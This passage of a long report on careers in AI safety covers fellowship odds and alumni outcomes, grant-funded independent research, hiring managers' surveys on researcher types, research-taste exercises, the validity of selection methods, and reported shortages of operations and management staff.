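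The staff post *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* also tells readers that they are "not a random draw" and suggests they compare themselves with past fellows. It estimates that an application takes two to four hours, so five would take 10 to 20 hours, which is little time for a chance at a career, even if the odds are poor. Some people spend much longer. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant describes answering written questions for 13 mentors and getting interviews with three of them. The applicant accepted an offer from another mentor, whose questions they hadn't had time to answer.

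Reapplying may help. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of new ones, though a third of those ranked got only a waiting-list place. Some returning applicants had presumably improved, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to return. Applying for different kinds of work also makes sense, because interpretability mentors gave more weight to mathematics, while mentors in control (keeping an untrusted model from doing damage) gave more to software engineering.

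### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS says 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and 10% have helped found an organisation in the field. An earlier figure, for people who finished before 2025, was about 80%. The share may have dropped only because recent fellows have had less time to find work.

MATS produced both numbers itself, and its announcement doesn't explain how it traced its 631 alumni. MATS (2026), the overview of the unsigned admissions analysis, warns that the alumni survey was voluntary and attracted the more successful people, so readers should treat the result as an upper limit. If the 75% comes from a similar survey, the true share is lower. MATS also picks people who want these careers and already show promise, and some would have found jobs in the field anyway.

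*Astra Fellowship* (bruce, 2026) reports that 80% of Astra's first cohort found full-time safety roles, again without giving a method. Business Today reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier Anthropic cohorts received job offers, and that Anthropic doesn't guarantee anyone a job. These offers are a narrower measure than full-time roles anywhere in the field, so the two programmes' results aren't comparable. Pivotal lists where some of its 129 alumni went, including the UK AI Security Institute and DeepMind, but this list of successes doesn't show how many alumni it omits.

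The 75% and 80% figures probably don't apply to the average fellow. The April survey estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026. If 80% of 2,000 found jobs in AI safety, 1,600 people would join the field in one year, more than the 1,100 who worked in it in September 2025. The estimate may double-count people who did two fellowships, and the field has grown since September, but it would still have to more than double in a year. Graduates of less famous programmes will also probably find it harder to get work than MATS alumni do.

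### Research on a grant

Some people work without an employer. John Wentworth, a former data scientist who had attended MIRI's summer programme, was 29 when he explained how to become an independent alignment researcher. He chose his own problems and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually got an answer within a month.

Most of the work of getting a grant comes before the application. Wentworth advised newcomers to read enough to understand what existing researchers are trying to do and why they disagree, then decide what the main obstacles to alignment are and how their own research would remove one of them. He thought the most common mistake was having no such explanation. He then advised them to publish their reasoning, with plenty of examples, on a site such as LessWrong, ask researchers directly for comments, and revise the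 plan. He guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly explain how their research would help would get funding, but he was writing when funders complained of too few good projects.

This route suits people who want to invent a new approach and don't mind that nobody agrees on the right one, as well as people who know something other alignment researchers don't. Wentworth took ideas from economics, systems biology and statistical mechanics. He never went to graduate school and said a doctorate wasn't necessary, but he thought most people would need roughly graduate-level knowledge, and his own undergraduate courses had been unusually advanced. The route is a poor choice for someone who has just finished an introductory course, or whose experiments need expensive computing and a team.

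Steven Byrnes took up alignment as a hobby in 2019, alongside a full-time job and children, and at first hoped only to write useful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad, but he came up with others and wrote about them for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned him down. Somebody passed the application on, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. Byrnes couldn't move to another city, so a grant suited him better than a job. Others could copy his persistence more easily than his training, which already included a doctorate in physics.

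The biggest problem is probably a lack of feedback. Wentworth conceded that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, since explaining what is wrong with one is a lot of work. An outsider who gets no response may therefore be unable to tell whether their idea is bad or is good but hard to follow. Another independent researcher, aged 50, proposed a quick test for people considering independent research. They should skim several research agendas and ask which looks most likely to work and where they could help. If the agendas all look equally good, they probably need a supervisor.

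Money is the other problem, because the Long-Term Future Fund, which Wentworth had recommended as the best source of it, closed in August 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million, an average of about $43,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a replacement that accepts applications from individuals and is starting with about $1 million. That would pay for about 23 grants of the old average size, although the fund hopes to raise much more. Grants will typically be between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

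In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers says it closed because other funders had since set up large programmes and the managers had better uses for their time. Some of its grants, including those to individuals, could also cause legal difficulties. Most of the remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new system shared by several funders. It expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and is also open to individuals.

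A grant typically lasts six months or a year. Researchers pay their own taxes, usually arrange their own health insurance if they are in the United States, and have to start looking for the next grant well before the current one ends. MATS now offers a steadier alternative for people with their own research agenda, a residency that lasts six to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. MATS says it judges applicants on their work rather than the titles on their CV, but it takes at most 30 people a year, and beginners will be competing with experienced researchers.

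### A self-taught engineer and a school-leaver

A self-taught 28-year-old web developer in Poland with five years of work experience and no degree might have about 12 free hours a week. A reading course might take her 30 hours, the mathematics she lacks 120, ARENA's exercises 200 and a small research project 150. The total is 500 hours, or about ten months. These are all rough guesses, and the mathematics could easily take her twice as long.

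In MATS's 2026 scoring formula for experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Ordinary software engineering was 30% of the technical part, so her five years of work, however good, could earn her at most 10.5% of the total. The formula also multiplied the research skills score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the mentors' topics. MATS may have changed the formula since, but a finished project on a safety question would probably help her more than another year of building websites.

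Her referees are all web developers at the moment, so she should also consider asking a mentor from SPAR or a similar part-time programme, who could comment on her research. She can apply to MATS, but not to the Anthropic programme, because Anthropic requires fellows to already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada and can't sponsor visas. She should apply directly for engineering jobs at safety organisations too, since a strong programmer may not need a fellowship first.

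An applicant accepted by MATS will get $19,200 and free housing for 12 weeks, but may have to resign from a job with no promise that the fellowship will be extended. Three to six months of savings would make that much less frightening. An applicant whom nobody accepts will still have learned machine learning, which other employers pay for.

The second example is an 18-year-old who has just left school and can't program. He is in much the same position as Yorick, who asked Anna Salamon for advice in 2009, except that he can now apply to MATS immediately. Applying would almost certainly be a waste of time, because he has no work for anyone to judge.

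He should start with a free reading course, mainly to find out whether the subject still interests him after six weeks. If it does, and he wants to do technical work, he might need 350 hours to learn Python properly, another 350 for the mathematics, and then the same 350 hours of exercises and project work as the engineer. Including the reading course, that is 1,080 hours, or nearly 17 months at 15 hours a week. Two or three years is more realistic, because most people lose months to wrong turns and he has to earn a living in the meantime. Fellowships don't pay people to learn the basics. A junior programming job would help him much more than warehouse shifts, which would pay the rent but leave him tired.

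For him, university is probably the better choice if he can go without crippling debt. Someone will mark his proofs, he can apply for internships, and many universities have student groups on AI safety. A degree also remains useful if he loses interest in AI safety or never gets a job in it. Chris Olah, who has no degree, tells almost everyone who asks that they should go. If he can't go, it would be sensible to apply Olah's test after six months and ask whether he has built something substantial without anybody making him.

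Nobody has published how many school-leavers have tried to enter the field without a degree, so their odds of success can't be reliably estimated. It can happen, since an early count of Anthropic's technical staff included one person with only a high-school equivalency certificate.

### Do credentials still matter?

People in the field often say that it doesn't care about credentials, and this is mostly true of the written rules. It is much harder to check whether it is true of admissions, because there are no published data on the highest degree held by fellows admitted to MATS or any of the other three programmes.

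MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 2% of applicants in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026 had no college education, or about 100 people out of 4,800. In the last of those cohorts, 64% had a master's degree or a doctorate. The table gives 0% without college for 2026, but its categories add up to only 75% that year, so the zero may be missing data. If MATS had accepted 5% of the roughly 100 applicants without college, about five would have got in, but the real number could be none or 15.

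References favour people who already have connections. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, 7.2% of those who didn't, and 4.4% of those with referees from industries other than AI. Much of this gap reflects experience, because people with a referee in the field have usually done some work in it. But that experience is easier to get in Berkeley or London than in a small town. Astra applicants need at least two referees, and ScholarsWorld, which reposted the requirements, says Constellation encourages them to include one from its network.

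Applicants' scores on a timed coding test predicted admission to MATS quite well but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings of those admitted. The unsigned analysis therefore recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, and showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee at a safety organisation. Together these changes could disadvantage a self-taught programmer, who can outscore a doctoral student on a coding test without knowing anybody. The evidence against the test is also weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only admitted applicants, and a test that doesn't separate good applicants from very good ones can still screen out bad ones.

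Applications as a whole were also poor predictors of mentors' ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that they explained 8% to 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort, and each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows. A rejection is therefore fairly weak evidence that someone would be bad at research, though it does suggest that similar programmes will reject them too.

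Savings matter at every stage before the fellowship. Someone who can live with their parents for a year can do the engineer's 500 hours in about three months, but someone with two jobs may never finish them. Full-time programmes are also difficult for people with children or other caring responsibilities. MATS sometimes allows participants to work 20 hours a week, but only if they are exceptionally strong candidates. People who need a J-1 visa can't work part-time in the US.

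A visa can require a degree even when the programme does not. Several J-1 categories expect one, although trainees can qualify with five years of work in their occupation instead, so the Polish engineer should ask MATS which category it uses before she resigns. A permanent job in the US may be harder still to get without a degree. Anthropic accepts experience equivalent to a bachelor's degree, but for the H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, three years of skilled work normally count as one year of university. She would therefore need 12 years of experience to replace a four-year degree, and she has five.

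## What hiring managers said they lacked, 2024 to 2025

MATS trains people for jobs at other organisations, and it has twice held interviews to learn whom those organisations want to hire. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and a few others. Kidd explains in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* that the field had become too large for a few people at MATS to follow by intuition. In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders.

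The people interviewed in 2024 spoke anonymously, which probably made them franker, but readers can't check who said what or how many agreed. For the 2025 study, MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Neither study covered applicants these organisations had rejected. MATS also has an interest in the answers, since a shortage of trained researchers strengthens the case for funding it.

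### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

The 2024 study divided researchers into three types. One type, the connector, uses theory to work out which new lines of research are worth starting. Paul Christiano, the olympiad medallist who later set up the Alignment Research Center, is an example. Most connectors can also run experiments, but they choose them based on a broad view of how AI might become dangerous. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, once asked another connector, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, how to produce more people like him. Shlegeris recommended textbooks on game theory and reading in evolutionary biology, history and psychology, because he gets his ideas from these subjects.

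An iterator takes an existing line of research and improves it by running one experiment after another. The main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who has contributed to many different projects by setting priorities well and using time that others spend waiting. An experienced iterator can predict how an experiment will probably turn out and knows what to run next as soon as a computer is free.

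Amplifiers make other researchers more productive by managing people or projects, or by explaining the work to outsiders. They understand the research but don't usually supply the ideas. Kidd, who fits this description himself, finished a doctorate in physics, found research less sociable than he wanted, and now runs a programme for other researchers.

yams and colleagues admit that the types overlap. For example, they class Chris Olah as an iterator, but he describes his attempt to understand neural networks as a bet that most other people weren't making, which sounds more like a connector.

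Iterators form their own hypotheses, according to Kidd, but they are easily mistaken for programmers who carry out instructions. He made the point when Jacob Haimes, interviewing him for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, passed on a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd had been an iterator himself as a doctoral student, when he tested new ideas within established theories of quantum physics without inventing a new theory.

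### Whom employers wanted in 2024

| Source of demand | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

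The companies had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. They also wanted very good programmers, because newcomers can easily get lost in a company's enormous codebase. Most small organisations had grown around one connector's idea and didn't want a second connector with a different idea. When these organisations reached about 20 staff, the founders could no longer manage everybody, so they started looking for amplifiers.

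Funders told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but saw too many speculative new agendas. They wanted more proposals within a few established directions. University researchers also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than the companies did, especially people who could relate today's language models to older work on AI.

Many MATS applicants hoped to become connectors, but hardly anyone wanted to hire connectors. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee said that "the ideas would have to be really good". A newcomer with a grand theory of alignment therefore had a worse chance of being hired than one who could run experiments quickly.

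These rankings depend on whether "wanted" means wanted in the largest numbers or wanted first. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important vacancy, and that one of its best-known papers would have been impossible without research engineers. One of the MATS researchers replied that a single manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. Several interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors. An organisation with those needs would hire mostly iterators, but it needs managers before it can use them.

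Another reader made a more basic criticism, comparing the study to asking companies how many chief executives they want. A company with a chief executive doesn't need another, but the economy may still need new companies. Similarly, existing organisations could have all the ideas they can use while the field is short of good ones. Several connectors who run research groups have told Kidd they have more ideas than people to test them. This won't reassure critics who think the current approaches can't work, because those groups are pursuing them.

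### What had changed by the end of 2025

Technical organisations still preferred iterators in late 2025, but most of those interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would do more of the daily work of running experiments. Forecasts of future needs in 2024 had shown no consistent trend. Demand for amplifiers was also growing, partly for work outside research.

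Some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that write whole software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they could see when the AI had designed something badly and tell it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted the code, and somebody later had to rewrite it.

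Organisations therefore predicted that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste and strategic judgement who could also direct AI systems and deal with other people. Kidd made a similar point in January 2026 in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, saying that coding agents were starting to reduce the engineering skill needed to do research. If more people can get an experiment to run, employers learn less about a candidate from seeing that they can do it.

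The 2025 study also separates two kinds of work at the large companies. Researchers test new safety methods, while other engineers build those methods into products. The engineering work involves many trade-offs, since a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it worse at following instructions or writing code. Companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. The work is almost impossible to learn outside a large company, so fellowships do little to help people get these jobs.

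The two sets of interviews had different participants and slightly different subjects, so some of the apparent change may come from who was asked. When a reader asked how accurate the 2024 report had been, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally assessed this, but he thought the three types had held up well. The forecast about junior work records what employers expected, and they can be wrong about their future needs.

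### Too few people to supervise

According to the 2025 study, the field is hard to enter mainly because there are too few supervisors. Many talented juniors want to work in AI safety, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. An organisation can therefore have the money to hire another beginner but nobody to teach them. It hires someone who already needs little supervision instead, and the beginner doesn't get the experience they need to work more independently.

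This is sensible for each organisation. If a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision and a beginner needs five, one bad hire takes up half of that time, possibly for a year, while a good hire with experience might need only one hour a week.

Hiring experienced people from one another's organisations is much worse for the field than training beginners. Suppose ten senior researchers each supervise four beginners, and half of those 40 people are ready to supervise others three years later. The field then has 30 supervisors, who can take on 120 beginners. If the ten hire experienced people from one another's organisations instead, the field still has ten supervisors. The organisation that trains a beginner also bears the whole cost, and a richer one may then hire the person away.

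The numbers in that example are invented, and the real shortage is hard to measure. Kidd still considers mentorship the main bottleneck. But he also told Haimes that 275 people had applied to be mentors for one summer's programme, and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them, including at least 100 who were good enough. Plenty of researchers seem willing to advise a newcomer for three months, so the shortage is probably of people who can supervise a permanent employee for several years alongside their own research.

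Internal approval, as well as supervision, can limit hiring. Some larger organisations told MATS they had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't get the posts approved. The 2024 study began as a check on the common claim that the field was short of research leaders, and found it only partly true. Medium-sized organisations did need more leadership, but even there, skill with people often mattered more than deep insight into the research. Several employers thought people with strong opinions about research were worse than average at compromising.

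### Why a colleague's word counts for so much

According to the 2025 study, the best evidence a candidate can have is a recommendation from someone the employer trusts who has worked directly with the candidate. It counts for more than a degree, an interview or even published papers.

This is because interviews and papers leave out much of what a colleague would see. An interviewer sees the candidate for an hour or so, usually at their best. A paper shows the finished result, but not how much of it came from co-authors or a supervisor. Someone who worked with the candidate for three months knows who had the ideas, what the candidate did when an experiment failed, and how often they needed help. How often they needed help is probably most important to an employer short of supervisors.

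The employer also needs to know the referee's standards. One interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. If a safety researcher has supervised 15 fellows and ranks the candidate second, the employer learns much more, especially if it has hired some of the other 14. Kidd thinks references from leading researchers are one reason MATS alumni have found it easier to raise money for new organisations.

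This puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A self-taught programmer may have a manager who can describe five years of excellent work, but nobody at a safety organisation knows how that manager judges people. Applicants usually get a better-known referee through a fellowship, but those who already have such a referee are more likely to be accepted. Experience in other fields doesn't necessarily remove the disadvantage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, averaging 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and consulting, who called the move into AI safety their most complicated career change.

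References also depend on where people live. Kidd advises anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job to move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers there share opinions they would not publish, and newcomers can meet many of them in a few weeks. But he recalls that in the summer of 2022 everyone moved there and very few people got jobs. Rent is extremely high, so moving without an offer is too risky for most people. Kidd thinks a three-month programme gives participants much of the same benefit without a permanent move.

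Publishing work is an easier way to become known. In Barnes's (2025) survey, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, people running organisations in the field strongly urged applicants to publish projects and writing so that employers could see what they can do. The findings were more encouraging than those of the MATS study. One to three years of relevant experience plus an introductory course could be enough for some jobs, though not for technical research. For researchers, public work is probably most useful as a way of finding a referee. Someone who repeats an experiment from a paper and sends its authors a careful question about the result gives them a reason to reply, and perhaps later to work together.

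No one has shown how accurate these references are. They may be very accurate, since they rest on months of observation. But if the same few dozen researchers judge most of the candidates, any prejudice they share will affect the same people in one application after another.

### Practising research taste

MATS calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It includes finding promising directions, choosing projects of the right size and setting priorities without constant guidance.

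Suppose a newcomer builds a detector to tell when a language model is lying. She needs taste at the start, to decide that one small model and 200 statements are enough for a first try. The detector gets 95% right. If she has good taste, she is suspicious of this score, reads the statements, and notices that most of the false ones contain the word "not". She writes new statements without this pattern, and the score drops to 55% because the detector had learned to spot that word. She then has to decide whether to spend another month on a better detector or drop the project.

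Beginners can learn to design experiments fairly quickly, because a bad design usually shows its faults within days. Learning to choose projects will probably take them much longer, since a bad choice may not become apparent for a year. In the meantime, they can work on a topic someone else has chosen.

Several exercises make the slow part faster:

- **Get ideas rated.** In *Research Taste Exercises* Olah accepts that a mentor's scores for a list of ideas are less reliable than doing the research, but they provide vastly more feedback. Someone whose projects take six months tests two ideas a year, and a mentor can score 20 in an afternoon.
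- **Guess the mentor's answer.** Before asking which of two experiments to run, the beginner writes down what the mentor will probably choose and why. A wrong guess shows exactly which consideration they missed. It also helps to repeat the mentor's reasons back in one's own words.
- **Guess the results of papers.** The reader stops after the description of the method and predicts what the researchers found. Published papers are a biased sample, though, because failed projects seldom appear.
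- **Keep a dated list of ideas.** Carlini, in *My research logfile*, published his old notes on possible papers about attacking machine-learning systems, stopping at 2019 so that he could judge them with hindsight. He had pursued only about one in five of the ideas he thought good enough to write down. A beginner could add a probability that each idea will work, then check a year later.

Olah also suggests reading the history of science and writing short explanations of why a problem is important. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares research to a market and says he prefers looking for work that others undervalue to working on what everybody agrees is important. That is a reason to be careful with the rating exercise, because a student who learns to predict the mentor's ratings perfectly also learns the mentor's mistakes. If the student and mentor still disagree after talking it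 over, and the experiment needs few resources, the student should run it.

There is little evidence that these methods of developing research taste work. Olah believes his own taste has improved and that the exercises have occasionally helped people he mentored, but he says he is hardly an expert. *Two rules for good research taste* is more pessimistic, saying that taste can't be passed on effectively without direct experience. Kidd has read a good deal about how to teach it and found no well-established method. He recommends forming many hypotheses, testing them and finding out which were right.

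Halfway through the programme, MATS fellows have to write a research plan explaining what danger they have in mind and how their project would reduce it. This doesn't always produce good researchers. Haimes, who works with Apart Research, had met one or two MATS alumni who had excellent technical skills but were weaker than he expected at forming a hypothesis and analysing the results. One or two people are far too few to judge a programme by, but they show that someone can be good at running experiments and still lack research taste.

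### How accurate is selection?

Kidd believes that choosing the right people matters more to MATS's results than training them. According to the 2024 study, MATS relied on selection because the skills take years to develop and the research phase then lasted only ten weeks. It was more reliable to take people who were already 90% of the way there.

Psychologists have studied for decades how well employers can do this. They measure a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means the scores are useless and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. The standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that many of these figures were much too high. The table comes from their 2023 follow-up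 for practitioners, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
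| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The dispute is about how to account for rejected applicants, who are missing from the data. If an employer hires only high scorers, the staff have similar scores, and the correlation between score and job performance is lower among them than among all applicants. Researchers used to correct for this by raising the figure. Sackett and colleagues pointed out that about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, who had usually been hired on some other basis. Their scores therefore varied more than the correction assumed, and it raised the figure too much. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenges the argument for leaving the correction out. Critics also object that the new figure for mental ability doesn't account for job complexity, which would matter for research. If the critics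 are right, the true correlations are somewhat higher than the revised ones.

Some of the practical advice holds whichever side of the dispute is right. In both columns of the table, a planned interview is a better predictor than a friendly chat, and years of experience predict very little. Work samples are less useful for beginners, because they test skills that a beginner would learn on the job. That is a problem for fellowships, which are supposed to teach those skills. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS, gives applicants a research task that takes about ten hours. Kidd thinks the task is extremely good at finding the best people, but the applicants who fail also spend ten hours on it. The table has no figure for references, the evidence that safety organisations trust most.

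What would a correlation of 0.4 mean for a programme that admits 3% of applicants? Suppose 10,000 people apply, the programme admits the 300 with the highest scores, and 300 people would have turned out to be the best researchers. If scores and later performance both follow a normal distribution, and do so jointly, the cut-off for the top 3% is 1.88 standard deviations above the average. The chance that one person is above it on both measures is about 0.0044. Dividing by 0.03 gives the share of the best people who get in:

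0.0044 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 0.147

The programme admits 44 of the best 300 applicants, about one in seven. A lottery would have admitted nine, so the selection is far better than chance. Most of the people it admits are not among the very best, but their average performance is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 82% of applicants.

The calculation assumes that the programme selects strictly by score, that everyone offered a place accepts it, and that the correlation is the same among outstanding applicants as among ordinary ones. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact correlation. The programme finds 7% of the best people at a correlation of 0.2 and 20% at 0.5. To find half of them, it would need a correlation above 0.8, about twice that of the best method in the table.

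A correlation of 0.4 seems a reasonable guess given MATS's own data. Its applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.28 to 0.58, although the correlation for all applicants, including those rejected, could be outside that range.

Kidd told Haimes that MATS rarely rejects people who are really good. If he means the top few percent of applicants, this is hard to believe, and MATS would have to track the people it rejects to find out. Missing them could greatly reduce the programme's impact, because he also thinks a small number of alumni will account for most of it. MATS could miss fewer of them by admitting more people. With the same correlation of 0.4, admitting 6% of applicants instead of 3% would raise the share of the best applicants who get in from 15% to 24%.

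For an applicant who knows nothing else about their chances, a rejection in this example lowers the probability of being among the best only from 3% to 2.6%.

### The proposed remedies and their costs

The people interviewed in 2025 suggested several ways to make hiring easier, including a standard evaluation that every fellow would get from their mentor at the end of a programme, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows from different programmes, and fellows without famous contacts would have a document that employers knew how to read. Writing the evaluations would take up some of the mentors' scarce time, and they would be useful only if mentors were willing to write negative ones. A poor evaluation from a mentor the fellow got on badly with might count against them in every later application. Programmes that advertise how many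 alumni find jobs would also be under pressure to make the evaluations generous.

Another proposal was a four-week work trial, purely to find out whether someone can work well in a particular organisation. MATS reports that this could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Only three such trials fit into a three-month fellowship, so screening that many would also require shorter gaps between rounds or more people at once. The trials would also burden candidates. A web developer with a permanent job might have to use a whole year's holiday for one trial, and a parent might not be able to go at all. Employers also complained that three months is often too short to tell whether someone is independent or merely works well under close supervision. A four-week trial can hardly settle that question, though it can show that a person is a poor fit.

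The last proposal was to let fellows practise on a large shared codebase like those companies use. They would have to navigate other people's code, propose changes and respond to criticism, which few learn from a small project of their own. Someone would have to pay for the computers and keep the system secure, and experienced engineers, whom organisations already lack as supervisors, would have to review the changes. An outsider can get some of this practice now by fixing bugs in a widely used open-source library. The maintainers may take weeks to answer, but their comments are usually public, so a future employer can read them.

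## Operations, management and policy: the shortages reported in 2018 and 2026

Research organisations also employ people who do no research, and 80,000 Hours argued in March 2018 that there were too few of them. *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018) counted operations management among the highest-impact roles in existential-risk work and in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the best ways of doing good. The two communities overlapped heavily, because effective altruists founded, staffed or funded many of the organisations working on existential risk.

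80,000 Hours has since updated the article and renamed it *Operations management in high-impact organisations*. The current version draws on twelve people who had done operations work, and describes the job as building systems more than doing chores. If a colleague asks for access to a document, a good operations manager shares it, and an excellent one also finds out why the colleague didn't have access and changes how the organisation shares files so that nobody has to ask again. At MIRI, work like this let researchers spend more than 95% of their time on research.

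The article doesn't list a doctorate or even a background in operations as a requirement, and it describes people who rose quickly from junior posts. Malo Bourgon joined MIRI to do operations and now runs it. Carrick Flynn flew from the United States at four days' notice for a three-week temporary job as office manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, and about two years later he was assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Flynn warned that his case wasn't typical, because he already had a strong CV. The article also says that people rarely move from operations into research, so operations was a poor route for someone who wanted to be a researcher.

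### How a shortage and a crowd of applicants can coexist

In 2016, 80,000 Hours began surveying the leaders of effective-altruist organisations about the staff they lacked. In 2017, 10 respondents named operations as a need of their own organisation and 13 as a need of the whole community. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports that these numbers rose to 20 and 21 in June 2018, the highest combined total for any skill. Votes for most other skills changed much less.

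Growing organisations may really have needed twice as much help with operations. But the survey took place three months after the article came out, mostly at a meeting of leaders who had probably heard the article's argument. 80,000 Hours supplied three of the 37 respondents. Only about ten worked at AI companies or groups that studied AI or existential risk. The others included people from animal and anti-poverty charities.

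The answers could also go out of date quickly. In 2016 organisations wanted web developers and engineers, but by 2018 both were near the bottom of the list. Someone who spent those two years learning web development because of the first survey would have finished after demand had fallen.

The survey also asked leaders how much money would compensate them if a typical recent hire had to stop working for three years. The median answer was $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one. Readers could easily conclude that these organisations were desperate for staff.

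Despite the reported shortages, many applicants struggled to get hired. In February 2019 a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described applying for about 20 posts in a year without getting one, and other well-qualified people replied with similar stories. Open Philanthropy had received more than 800 applications for research analyst posts in 2018 and hired five people. In a 2019 survey of the wider community, 607 people had never worked at an effective-altruist organisation but had applied to one or planned to, compared with 296 who had worked at one.

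Both sides could be right, because the more specific a profile is, the harder it is to hire for, as 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* explains. Suppose ten organisations each want an operations director who has managed 30 people, knows the field and will move to Oxford or Berkeley. If 400 people apply and only four of them fit, six posts stay empty and 396 people get rejections. A shortage of this kind suggests that most people can't easily fill the gap.

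Organisations also differ in funding. *Talent vs. funding constraints* compares two that have ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million and can't afford to hire the suitable people who write to it. An applicant may therefore be rejected despite being good enough for the work.

The large sums are also misleading because leaders were valuing someone they had already found and trained, whereas a new applicant would still take months to find and train. If the second-best candidate for a post is almost as good as the best, the organisation is only slightly worse off if it loses the best one before the decision. 80,000 Hours later said it had little confidence in these figures and advised readers not to rely on them. Leaders' answers also didn't cover how many other people with the same skills want the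 same job, which is what an applicant most needs to know.

### The reports of 2026

Talk of operations careers faded over the next few years, as *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* observed. By 2026 the shortage was a popular topic again, but organisations now had plenty of keen juniors and complained that they lacked experienced managers.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, found that senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. The main reason is growth. For example, one non-profit planned to grow from about 40 to 80 staff within a year. Its founders could perhaps manage 40 people through a few colleagues and a shared calendar, but an organisation of 80 needs budgets, pay scales and managers who can train other managers.

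Topaz (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, attributes the shortage of generalists to the way people enter the field. Technical and policy programmes train thousands of people a year, and juniors who would make good managers join them because they can find no similar way into management. Topaz and her co-authors had a reason to favour this conclusion, since they were also announcing the Generator Residency, a programme for generalists run by Constellation and Kairos, a non-profit that supports university AI safety groups. However, they had also watched two years of applicants go through such programmes.

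Another study came from two people who were trying to enter AI safety themselves, one from business operations and the other from technology consulting. They wrote to about 20 organisations and got replies from 12. Their analysis uses seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written answer. Most of the organisations worked on governance or field-building (recruiting, training, funding and connecting people in the field), so the study contains little about technical research groups. The two interviewers had initially hoped to set up a fellowship for generalists, and they listed this among their biases.

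The interviewees agreed most that generalists usually get hired through someone they know. They agreed less about the shortage. One person who matches candidates with jobs said that about half of the roles they fill each year are in or close to operations. The head of a small, established research organisation said that operations was not one of its main problems, because it had just hired someone through a referral. An organisation with good contacts may not notice a shortage until somebody leaves.

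The broadest account is a review of hiring needs from the same spring. Its author, a field-builder, collected the posts and documents she could find from the previous three years and interviewed five senior operations staff. She concluded that organisations wanted experienced people who were committed to the mission, but mostly had to choose between committed juniors and experienced people without that commitment. She found only anecdotes about leaders and founders. She had been in AI safety for four months, and she warned that a few people, especially at MATS and Coefficient Giving, had written much of the available material. The 2026 reports also draw on one another, so they contain fewer separate observations than one would expect from their number.

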